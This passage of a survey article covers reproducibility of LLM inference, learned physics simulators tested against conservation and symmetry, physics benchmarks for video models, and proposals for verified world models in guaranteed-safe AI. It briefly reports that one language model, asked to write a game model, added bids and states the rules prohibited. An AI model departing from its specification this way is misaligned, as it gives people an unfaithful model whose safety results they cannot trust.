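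Rare changes accumulate over a long answer. On school mathematics problems, 53.8 per cent of answers differed in at least one place between the two batch sizes. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty then trained the model to score its first choice further above the alternatives, which reduced the figure to 38.1 per cent but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Scores can also differ between machines. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9 per cent across 12 hardware and batch settings.

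When a program samples tokens instead of picking the highest-scoring one, rounding changes the probabilities it samples from. In bfloat16, rounding typically changed the gap between the two leading scores by 0.084, enough to turn an even choice into 52:48. About one change in a thousand exceeded 0.375, which would make it 59:41. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed for sampling does not prevent this, because the seed controls only the draw from those probabilities.

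Engineers now have several remedies. The serving program SGLang gained a deterministic mode in September 2025 (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025), and vLLM, another widely used program, has one too. *LLM-42* (2026) keeps the fast code, checks its tokens against a slower run with a fixed order, and goes back when they differ. The overhead has been falling. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead from batch-independent code built into both the training and use of the Chinese model, and *Detent* (2026) reports speeds close to those of standard serving software.

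These methods make the result repeatable on one kind of chip. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical outputs for identical inputs once the chip model, software versions, number format and division of work between chips are all fixed. A complete description of a frozen network must therefore include these settings as well as the weights. Cooper and colleagues remove some of the dependence on the chip by fixing the order of every addition in the network's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. In their tests, these layers gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips, and the whole system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the leading earlier method. The other parts of the network, including attention, use standard code whose results could in principle differ between chips.

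## Learned simulators checked against conservation laws and symmetries

An engineer who has fixed a network's weights, chip and software still does not know how it behaves on inputs outside the test data. Some physical requirements, however, hold for every input. For example, the total energy of an isolated system stays constant, and if the laws have no preferred direction, rotating the whole scene should rotate the prediction in the same way. An engineer can check these requirements without a recording of the correct answer, and so can test the network on states that nobody has measured.

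### Why one-step tests miss energy drift

Suppose a learned simulator adds 0.01 per cent to a system's energy at every step. After 10,000 steps, it has multiplied the energy by 1.0001^10,000, or about 2.7. If the simulator instead added or removed 0.01 per cent at random, the errors would mostly cancel and the energy would typically be off by 1 per cent. A test that measures only the average size of the one-step error would give both simulators the same excellent score.

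A weight on a spring shows where a steady gain can come from. Let q be its position and p its momentum, in units that make the energy (q² + p²)/2. The most obvious way to advance the motion by a short time h is

q′ = q + hp and p′ = p − hq

This multiplies the energy by 1 + h² at every step, which is 1.0001 when h is 0.01. Now update the momentum first and use the new value to update the position:

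p′ = p − hq and q′ = q + hp′

The second version takes no more computation, but it keeps q² + p² − hqp exactly constant. With h = 0.01, the energy therefore stays within about 1 per cent of its starting value, however long the simulation runs. The second version is symplectic, which for one position and one momentum means that it preserves areas in the (q, p) plane. The first version enlarges every area by a factor of 1 + h².

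### Conserving a learned energy

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, tested whether symplectic updates help when a network has to learn the energy. Their main system is three bodies that attract each other by gravity. One network learns an energy function H(q, p), and a symplectic update called leapfrog then follows Hamilton's equations:

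dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Leapfrog does not conserve H exactly, but it nearly conserves a slightly altered version of H for very long times if H is smooth, the steps are small and the motion stays in a bounded region.

The researchers compared this network with four others of about the same size, roughly 139,000 parameters. One predicts the next state directly. Two more do the same but were penalized during training for changing the true energy. The fourth, a neural ODE, learns the rates of change and integrates them with a standard non-symplectic method. All were trained on single steps and then run for 2,000 steps, 100 times the training horizon. The table gives the change in the true energy as a multiple of its initial size. The last column gives the number of runs, out of 192, that ended in infinite or undefined numbers.

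| Network | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | Runs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 2.6 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 61 |
| Light energy penalty | 3.3 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 123 |
| Heavy energy penalty | 0.011 | 0.33 | 115 to over 10,000 | 0 |
| Neural ODE | 0.08 | 300 to 4,000 | over 10,000 | 0 |
| Symplectic | 0.40 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 0 |

At 100 steps, the network with the heavy penalty has one thirty-sixth of the symplectic network's drift, so an engineer who stopped there would pick it. By 2,000 steps, it drifts more than the symplectic network.

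The symplectic network is still far from accurate: its energy error is seven times the initial energy. The update preserves the learned energy, but the true energy can drift wherever the two functions differ.

### When the law changes

Energy is conserved whether bodies attract or repel each other, so conservation does not determine what a network should predict if gravity changes sign.

Wang and colleagues trained the symplectic network only on attraction, with a positive gravitational constant G, then tested it at G = −0.5, −1 and −1.5. The network receives G as an input, but its training data do not constrain its predictions for negative values. At all three values, its predictions were closer to the attractive motion than to the correct repulsive motion. The squared error, divided by the variance of the correct trajectory, rose from 0.76 with 32 training trajectories to 2.67 with 512,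 because each added trajectory was another example of attraction.

The remedy is to write the potential energy as G × U(q) and have the network learn only U, which guarantees that the force changes sign with G. This factored network followed the repulsive motion at all three values, with errors between 0.03 and 0.18.

The researchers conclude that conservation gives stability but not the response to a changed law, and that factoring gives that response but not stability. The first claim is well supported, because the symplectic network without factoring stayed bounded and never reversed. The second depends on a factored network without conservation, which they report as reversing correctly but diverging. However, they warn in an appendix that closeness to one reference or the other means little once a run has diverged. Better evidence comes from a simpler test on coupled springs, in which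 nothing diverged and the factored form had an error of 0.0035 at an unseen coupling, against 0.985 for an unrestricted form.

Factoring also depends on the engineer supplying the right formula. When the true force depended on G², a network built to be linear in G fitted the training data almost as well as the correct form (error of 0.014 against 0.010), but predicted a reversal that does not happen. Experiments with positive G could not reliably distinguish the candidate formulas, but a single experiment at G = −1 always did.

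### What keeps a long simulation bounded

In October, the same four researchers followed up with *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (Wang, Priye and colleagues, 2026), which studies charged particles in a ring-shaped cavity, charged particles on a 64 × 64 grid, and shallow water. The networks have only 8,000 to 12,000 parameters, and the runs lasted 50,000 steps. Before training, the researchers ran the reference simulators over the full length and found two integration faults and a spurious force, which would have looked like instability in the learned models if left in place.

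A system can conserve an energy and still be unbounded. For example, (p² − q²)/2 can stay constant while p and q both grow without limit. In the cavity, a network with an unrestricted energy fitted the training data and answered questions about changed laws correctly, but its long runs diverged by a factor of about 30 million. Restricting the energy to functions that rise in every direction kept all five trained networks bounded.

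A second condition, which mattered as much, is that the particles' force on the field and the field's force on the particles come from the same interaction energy, so that the two energy exchanges cancel. When a control network learned the two forces separately, the small mismatch between them did a little work in every cycle, and only one training run in five stayed bounded. In the shallow-water model, a control that kept the matched forces and learned the effect of gravity freely stayed bounded but failed when gravity changed. This result supports the September conclusion more cleanly than the diverging network did.

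Many real systems lose energy, so models of them should not be required to conserve it strictly. The October networks include a friction term whose rate is a square, so it cannot be negative. One network, trained on cavities with and without friction, learned a rate of 0.000012 for the frictionless cavity and 0.481 for the cavity whose true rate was 0.5. When the rate was allowed to be negative, three of five networks learned a slightly negative rate for the frictionless cavity, which makes the modelled cavity a source of energy.

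### On every path, or only on average

A stochastic simulator can conserve a quantity such as energy in two senses. Let C(x) be the value of that quantity in state x, and let X′ be the random next state. Conservation on every path requires C(X′) = C(x) with probability 1. Conservation on average requires only that the mean of C(X′), given x, equals C(x).

Suppose each step multiplies the energy by 1.01 or 0.99 with equal probability. The expected energy stays exactly right at every step, so averaging over many runs would not reveal the errors in individual runs. After 10,000 steps, the median run has 61 per cent of its original energy, and about one run in six has less than 23 per cent. An alarm set to sound when the energy exceeds 1.5 times its starting value should never sound, but it would be sounding in about 18 per cent of runs.

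Both properties survive composition if they hold for every input, not just for the training states.

Which version to demand depends on the system. The hopping particle in Extropic's simulated program needs the strict one, since an average of one particle could come from runs with none and runs with two. A system in contact with a heat bath should satisfy neither, because it constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings. What physics fixes there is the balance between friction, which removes energy, and random kicks, which return it:

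variance of the kicks per unit time = 2 × friction × kT

With this balance, the system settles at temperature T. In October, Wang and colleagues started their cavity cold and compared its final temperature with the bath's. The cavity's temperature was off by 0.3 per cent with the structured network and about a million times too high with an unstructured network of the same size. The magnetic part of the field is a stronger test because neither friction nor kicks act on it directly, so it could reach the right temperature only through the coupling the network had learned.

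### Climate emulators

The atmosphere exchanges water and energy with its surroundings, so climate modellers check budgets. The mass of dry air should stay fixed, the mass of water in the air should change by evaporation minus precipitation, and the energy should change by the amount that enters minus the amount that leaves.

*ACE* (Watt-Meyer and colleagues, 2023) trained a network to imitate a global atmospheric model in six-hour steps. The network ran stably for 100 years, or about 146,000 steps, and nearly balanced the water budget even though nothing in its design enforced that balance. Its successor, *ACE2* (2024), conserves the global totals of dry air and water exactly. After each step, a fixed correction shifts the air pressure by the same amount everywhere and rescales the precipitation.

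Such a correction guarantees the right total but can put the water in the wrong places. Suppose 100 units evaporate, 98 fall as rain, and the water in the air grows by 1, leaving one unit missing. Raising all precipitation by about 1 per cent closes the budget. But if the missing unit was a storm over one stretch of ocean, the corrected output still lacks the storm and has slightly too much rain elsewhere.

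Energy was harder to conserve. In *ACE2-SOM* (2024), Clark and colleagues coupled the emulator to a simple ocean and trained it on climates that had settled at various levels of carbon dioxide. It reproduced settled climates well, including at carbon dioxide levels absent from the training data. But the training data included no climates in transition, and when they abruptly quadrupled the carbon dioxide, the atmosphere changed to its new state far too quickly and violated global energy conservation.

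### Measuring physics in generated video

Physical laws are harder to check in a video model than in an emulator of the atmosphere, because the video model outputs only pixels rather than temperatures and pressures. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 papers on world models, 163 of which built one. Only 6 of those 163 models let a user query the states of objects or physical parameters at run time. With the rest, the user has to infer masses and speeds from the images before checking any law.

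Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, do this for car crashes. Their benchmark, CrashTwin, gives a video model the first frame and a description of a collision. A chain of vision networks then tracks both vehicles in the generated clip, estimates their distance and removes the camera's own motion. From the resulting speeds and assumed masses, the benchmark computes

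momentum residual = |momentum after − momentum before| / Σ mass × speed before

over a quarter of a second on either side of the impact. A second score counts any gain in kinetic energy, since a crash should only lose it.

| Video | Momentum residual | Energy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated crashes, from the simulator's own records | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| The same crashes, measured from pixels | 0.27 | 0.21 |
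| Ground-truth videos for the benchmark | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Cosmos-Predict2-14B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| SkyReel-1.3B | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The first two rows show that measurement error causes most of the apparent violation in a genuine crash. Chen and colleagues argue that measurement error cannot explain the main differences between models, because the confidence intervals of the average scores are narrower than the typical gap between models. But those intervals reflect the limited number of clips, not the bias from measuring pixels. For momentum, that bias is 0.19, larger than the typical gap of 0.10, and it could differ between models if some produce videos that are harder to track.

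The scores also combine two kinds of failure, clips with no collision and clips with a physically inaccurate one. If the cars never touch, the clip receives a fixed penalty of 1 on every collision measure. A model that produced no collision in 54 per cent of its clips, and matched the ground-truth videos in the rest, would score 0.68 for momentum, the same as Cosmos-Predict2-14B. SkyReel's scores are all close to 1, which suggests that many of its clips contained no detectable crash.

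Using human raters avoids the tracking problem. In *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026), 459 people rated 2,000 videos from eight models on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings covered 13 physical laws and general qualities such as whether objects persist. After quality checks, the researchers kept the ratings of 352 people. The two best models, Wan2.2-27B-A14B and Veo 3.1, tied at 3.28. Scores were lowest for solid objects, averaging 2.79, compared with 3.08 for fluids and 3.24 for light and shadow.

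Two random halves of the raters ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But two people comparing the same pair of videos agreed only 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The ratings are therefore good evidence about the models when combined, but poor evidence about any single clip.

Lin and colleagues also trained an automatic judge, PhyJudge-9B, on the human ratings of seven models and tested it on the eighth, Veo 3.1. They measured bias, the difference between a judge's average score and the human average for each law or quality. PhyJudge's bias was 3.3 per cent, against 13.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 16.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On one clip of a teapot turning in front of a mirror, people gave an average of 4.4, PhyJudge 4.6 and Gemini 2.2. A low bias on one model's videos does not show that a judge can spot violations,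 because a judge that gave every video the human average would have zero bias and could not tell a good video from a bad one.

### Symmetry for stochastic maps

A symmetry is easier to check than a conservation law when the network is random, because it concerns the whole output distribution. Let g be a transformation such as a rotation. A stochastic map k is equivariant if, for every input x and every g in the chosen group,

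k(dy | g·x) = g·k(dy | x)

The right-hand side is the distribution obtained by drawing an output for x and then transforming it by g. For finite sets, the condition is k(g·y | g·x) = k(y | x). The condition applies to distributions, so individual samples need not match.

Cornish gives a recipe that turns any network k into an equivariant one:

1. Draw a rotation G from a distribution that may depend on the input x.
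2. Undo that rotation on the input, and draw Y from k given G⁻¹·x.
3. Return G·Y.

The distribution in step 1 must be equivariant, so that rotating the input by h turns G into hG, and step 3 must reuse the G from step 1. For the input h·x, the network then receives (hG)⁻¹·h·x = G⁻¹·x, the same as it does for x. The output is hG·Y, which is the old output rotated by h. The recipe uses only copying and composition, so this proof works in any Markov category where the group is defined.

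Suppose that when someone pushes a puck on a table, it slides straight ahead with probability 0.9 and otherwise bounces back. A network has learned these probabilities correctly only for pushes to the north. The symmetry group consists of the rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

| Probability of sliding straight ahead | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
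| G uniform over the four turns | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| G chosen so that the network always sees a northward push | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| G chosen so that the network always sees a westward push | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The last three rows are all exactly symmetric, but only one is correct. The uniform choice introduces an error in the one direction the network had learned correctly.

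Any compact group, such as the rotations, has a uniform distribution, which Cornish treats as a starting point. One first uses it to symmetrise a second network, which selects G, and then trains both networks together. Shifts in space have no uniform distribution, because space is unbounded. For a cloud of points, one can instead subtract the average position, run the network and add the average back.

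The experiments covered four mathematical tasks, such as inverting a matrix, in a range of dimensions. The trained choice of G did at least as well as every alternative. Networks with the symmetry built into each layer did well in low dimensions but scaled poorly, and the uniform choice of G was among the worst. The final predictors averaged over many draws to give a single answer, so the experiments did not test a symmetrised simulator whose output stays random. Cornish describes the experiments as a proof of concept and leaves such simulators to future work.

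A composition of equivariant maps is equivariant, so a symmetry built into every part of a world model holds exactly for the whole model, over any number of steps. The engineer must still choose a symmetry that the world has. For example, gravity pulls objects down, so a simulator of a room should respect rotations about a vertical axis but not rotations that turn the floor into a wall.

### A simulator in which nothing moves

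Passing conservation and symmetry checks is necessary but not sufficient for a simulator of an isolated system to be correct. For example, a simulator that always returns the state it was given has zero energy drift after any number of steps, conserves mass, momentum and charge on every path, and is equivariant under every transformation. Wang and colleagues warn in their October paper that drift can look flat merely because a model predicts trivial motion.

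In *FoLaSim*, a November paper on robots and other mechanisms, Gu and Yan (2026) ask which further tests would identify the law. They start by checking forces as well as energy. Suppose a light, horizontal arm holds a 1 kg weight half a metre from its joint, with the motor switched off. A forecast that the arm stays still conserves energy, because no force does work when nothing moves. But gravity exerts a turning force of 4.9 newton metres that nothing opposes, so the arm should fall. Gu and Yan report the missing opposing force as "unexplained effort".

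They then compare forecasts across pairs of simulated mechanisms. Some pairs look different but obey the same law of motion, and others look identical but have different densities. Four tests use these pairs:

| Test | Requirement | Simulator in which nothing moves |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Mechanisms with the same law respond alike, whatever they look like | Passes |
| Adjustment | Changing the law changes the acceleration by the right amount | Fails |
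| Consistency | A single law explains the responses to all forces and starting states | Fails |
| Anchor | On one reference mechanism, known forces produce the correct acceleration | Fails |

Gu and Yan prove that a simulator gives the correct acceleration in every case if and only if it meets all four requirements. The proof assumes that a chain of such pairs links every mechanism to the reference mechanism, that the true laws belong to a declared family, and that the anchor's forces are enough to distinguish the members of that family. The anchor determines the law for the reference mechanism, consistency extends it to all forces, and the other two requirements extend it along the chain to the other mechanisms.

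If a learned simulator gets all masses, frictional forces and gravitational forces wrong by the same factor, it still predicts unpowered motion correctly. Video of a freely swinging arm therefore cannot reveal the error, which can be detected only by applying a force of known strength.

Four video models failed to adjust when the density of simple mechanisms changed. One of them, LingBot-VA, predicted almost no motion, much like the simulator in which nothing moves, so its forecasts agreed across mechanisms with the same law but were all wrong. This was a severe test because the mechanisms were unlike anything in ordinary video. Smaller networks that received exact positions and were trained on such pairs did use the evidence about density.

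Unexplained effort can also reveal errors that don't show in the path. One simulator with a wrong law stayed within 0.01 radians of the correct path because the robot's controller kept correcting the motion, but it left 0.26 newton metres of effort unexplained. This advantage depends on precise measurements. At video frame rates, noise in the estimated accelerations hides moderate faults from this check, and comparing paths without a controller detects them more often.

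For a stochastic simulator, the theorem covers only the average acceleration, so passing all four tests does not establish the probability that the arm hits something.

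## Proposals for verified world models with learned parts

An engineer who has tested a learned simulator may want to use it in a safety proof for a larger system. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of sufficiently capable or risky AI systems should have to supply quantitative safety guarantees. A guarantee of the kind they propose has three parts:

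- The world model predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

### How much of the world model can be learned

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide:

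| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with all assumptions implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A trained generator of causal models, which people test against models they wrote themselves |
| 3 | Causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts audit in full |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
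| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

A learned camera or climate emulator would be at level 1. One system can mix levels, for example by using a strict model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

If people cannot write the whole model, a language model could write it as a probabilistic program that people can read. Alternatively, a network could learn a distribution over possible theories given the data. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this distribution to approach the exact Bayesian posterior with more training, and suggest estimating the remaining error by sampling. Because human behaviour is hard to predict accurately with a readable model, they recommend listing possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for each.

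### ARIA's modelling language

Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA asked researchers to define a language in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications, neural controllers and proofs. The language should express differential equations, Markov decision processes, language models and diffusion models, and connect different kinds of model. It should combine probability with unknown choices, for which ARIA suggests credal sets. Users should also be able to prove that one model matches another exactly, safely simplifies it, or stays within a bounded distance of it.

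ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists 22 funded theory projects. Fabio Zanasi at University College London is working on axioms for string diagrams of probabilistic processes, and Pawel Sobocinski in Tallinn on a diagrammatic logic for models and specifications. Sam Staton, whose named unknown choices keep track of networks that share weights, has a project on categorical probability. According to ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024), he spoke on imprecise probability at a workshop in March 2024, where participants discussed using named unknowns in Bayesian inference.

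ARIA had also set aside £18 million for a team to develop AI systems that would use the language, but it cancelled this part in 2025. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

The programme's new director, Nora Ammann, set out version 2 of its thesis in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The £18 million now goes towards the modelling and proof tools. The original thesis also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall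 for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

### What the proposals require of a trained network

Neither Dalrymple and colleagues nor Ammann sets a maximum distance between a trained network and its reference model, or specifies the inputs over which that limit must hold. Level 2 requires the network to give "sufficient credence" to models written by people, but does not quantify "sufficient".

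ARIA's 2024 call describes a language that could represent a neural network with 100 million parameters "without abstracting it as a black box", so that proofs can use the network's internal structure. Ammann treats a neural network as a continuous function, which the language can already express, and considers the remaining challenge mainly practical.

This approach is reasonable for a neural controller, because the proof depends on what the controller computes and the network in the proof is the one that will run. A network that represents part of the world, such as a camera, must also resemble that part. If the network's output is random, the description must also include the noise source and temperature.

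### Contracts between components

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that describes each component by a contract, which consists of assumptions and a guarantee that must hold whenever the assumptions do. For example, a laser sensor's contract might guarantee that its distances are accurate to 0.1 metres if there is no rain or snow.

The evidence for a contract can be a set of simulation tests, a proof in the computer-checked language Lean, or an assumption such as a manufacturer's specification. Each piece of evidence gives a lower bound p on the probability that a run satisfies the contract, and a confidence c that this bound is correct. A proof gives p = 1 with certainty. Two contracts combine as follows:

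p = p₁ + p₂ − 1 and c = c₁ × c₂

The first formula adds the two failure probabilities, so it holds even if the components tend to fail together. The second assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Without that assumption the confidence would be c₁ + c₂ − 1, but two confidences of 99.9 per cent give about 99.8 per cent either way. The bound on p weakens faster, falling to zero for a hundred components that each have p = 0.99.

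Both bounds must refer to the same distribution over runs of the whole system. If an engineer retrains the perception network, the car drives differently, so earlier tests of the other components no longer represent the runs that will occur. Vin and colleagues' claim that only the changed components need new evidence is true when the unchanged components have proofs, which hold for every run, but not in general when they have only test results.

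Vin and colleagues' main example is a car that must stay more than 5 metres behind the one ahead. The car takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. If two readings are within 0.1 metres of the true distance, so is the median. They assume that the radar is this accurate when the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is when the air is clear. Both conditions hold in about 35 per cent of scenes. A proof covers these scenes, so all eight hours of simulation can be used for the rest.

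| | All scenes tested | Tests combined with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs with accurate distances | 3,374 | 3,446 |
| Simulated runs with inaccurate distances | 220 | 197 |
| Runs counted as accurate without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
| Lower bound for accurate distances | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Assumed lower bound for the brakes | 99% | 99% |
| Lower bound for the whole car, at 99.8% confidence | 91.55% | 94.59% |

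These counts cast doubt on the sensor assumptions. If distances were always accurate in the scenes covered by the proof, about 3.6 per cent of runs should have failed when all scenes were tested, but 6.1 per cent did. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain the difference. Unless the two tests drew their scenes differently, the simulated sensors also failed in about 7 per cent of the runs where the proof assumes they cannot. The simulated radar becomes less reliable as the car ahead gets narrower, and it may sometimes fail even at widths above 1.8 metres. In that case, the proof would still be valid, but the 94.59 per cent bound would rest on a false assumption.

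The example also contains no trained network. The camera is meant to use machine learning, but the simulation replaces its output with the true distance plus a small random error. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and real roads to future work.

In a second example, a drone flies along a wall in the wind. None of the simulated runs failed. Treating 53 per cent of scenes as proved raised the lower bound from 99.61 to 99.81 per cent.

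### Handing doubtful cases to a solver

*Hybrid Neural World Models* (Lakshmanan and Chopra, 2026) checks each prediction as it is made, whereas a contract fixes in advance the conditions that a component can handle. The paper's network can predict a physical system's state after various lengths of time in a single pass. To check a prediction over time T, the method compares it with two successive predictions over T/2. Under the exact law, two half-steps give the same state as the full step, so any disagreement reveals an error. If the disagreement is above a threshold, a conventional solver does the calculation instead.

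Suppose the network's error is at most ε for both the full step and the half-step, and the exact half-step enlarges differences by a factor of at most L. The disagreement is then at most ε(2 + L), so a larger disagreement proves that the network's error exceeds ε in at least one step. A small disagreement does not prove that the network is accurate, because a network that returns its input unchanged has zero disagreement. When Lakshmanan and Chopra trained networks only to minimize the disagreement, the networks learned to return their input unchanged.

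The tests covered chemical waves, gas flows with shocks, and a bouncing ball. Sending the most doubtful quarter of trajectories to the solver reduced the average error by 43 to 52 per cent and was about three times as fast as using the solver for every trajectory. Sending a random quarter would have reduced the error by about 25 per cent.

The disagreement between the full step and the two half-steps identified the worst trajectories better than chance in 53 of 54 test settings. The exception was a ball with unfamiliar gravity and bounciness, where most of the error came from miscounting collisions with the walls. The three-quarters of trajectories still handled by the network have no error bound. For a stochastic network, the distributions produced by the full step and the two half-steps would have to agree, which is much harder to test.

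### World models written by language models

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write a whole world model from a description. The output had to list the players, states, actions and probabilities explicitly. The researchers wrote reference models for nine simple games and asked each of five language models for three versions of each game, 135 in total.

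All but one of the generated models passed mechanical checks, such as whether the probabilities add up to 1. Only 28 matched the reference exactly over the first three moves. The agreement score in the table ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a generated model omits or adds structure.

| Language model | Exact matches out of 27 | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 0.47 |
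| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.17 |

In the games, the models mostly added structure. One game allowed two bids and prohibited inventing others, but Claude Opus 5 wrote a version with four bids and 101 states. All 135 versions passed an automatic check, which tested only whether the expected elements were present and so could not detect such additions.

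In open-ended situations, four of the five language models more often left out expected elements. For a safety proof, omissions are usually worse than additions, because the proof does not cover a possible action that the model omits. If the verifier considers everything that other people might do, adding a few impossible actions can only make the proof harder.

Splitting one state into two equivalent ones lowers a version's score against the reference without changing the game, so the 28 exact matches probably understate how many versions were faithful. Djaffal and colleagues plan to compare models by bisimulation, which would ignore such differences. They have not measured how the mismatches affect the plans or safety results computed from these models.

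### Proofs about unfaithful models

The main objection to guaranteed safety is that a proof about a model gives no assurance about the world if the model misrepresents it. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to one version of this objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough.

Proponents reply that a world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 0.37. But someone has to establish that ε holds in the situations that the AI system creates, which may not resemble the test data.

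They also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that accurate world models must then be possible. This is less convincing, because such a system needs to predict only the results of its own plan, while a verifier has to cover everything the system might do. The system's knowledge may also be in weights that nobody can audit.

Proponents' best reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. ScenicProver's sensor assumptions, for example, are written out, so anyone can compare them with the published test counts.

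Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, accepts the need for world models but argues that they must not be neural networks. Worden compares a large network to a calculator that looks up every product in a huge table of unknown origin, so that passing 120 tests shows only that it works in those 120 cases. This claim is too strong. If the tests are random draws from the cases that will occur, 120 passes give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 2.5 per cent. Proofs can also cover untested cases. Akinwande and colleagues study a car that brakes using a neural network's reading of generated camera images, and their proofs hold for every state in a region, although their networks are small. Worden's argument is stronger for large networks on unfamiliar inputs, but avoiding neural networks does not make a model faithful. Many of the generated games appear to have been wrong, even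 though all were readable programs or tables.

AI has made the proofs much faster to write. Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the car by hand, which took a long time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, wrote the proofs for the drone, a problem of similar complexity, in a few minutes. Lean checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them. This speed makes it practical for an engineer to redo a proof whenever a component changes, or to prove safety under weaker assumptions, such as a radar error of 0.3 metres instead of 0.1.

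Lean checks only that the conclusion follows from the written assumptions. Measurements are still needed to determine whether a real radar satisfies them. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and wants both tools that help people audit them and monitors that compare new observations with the world model while the system runs.
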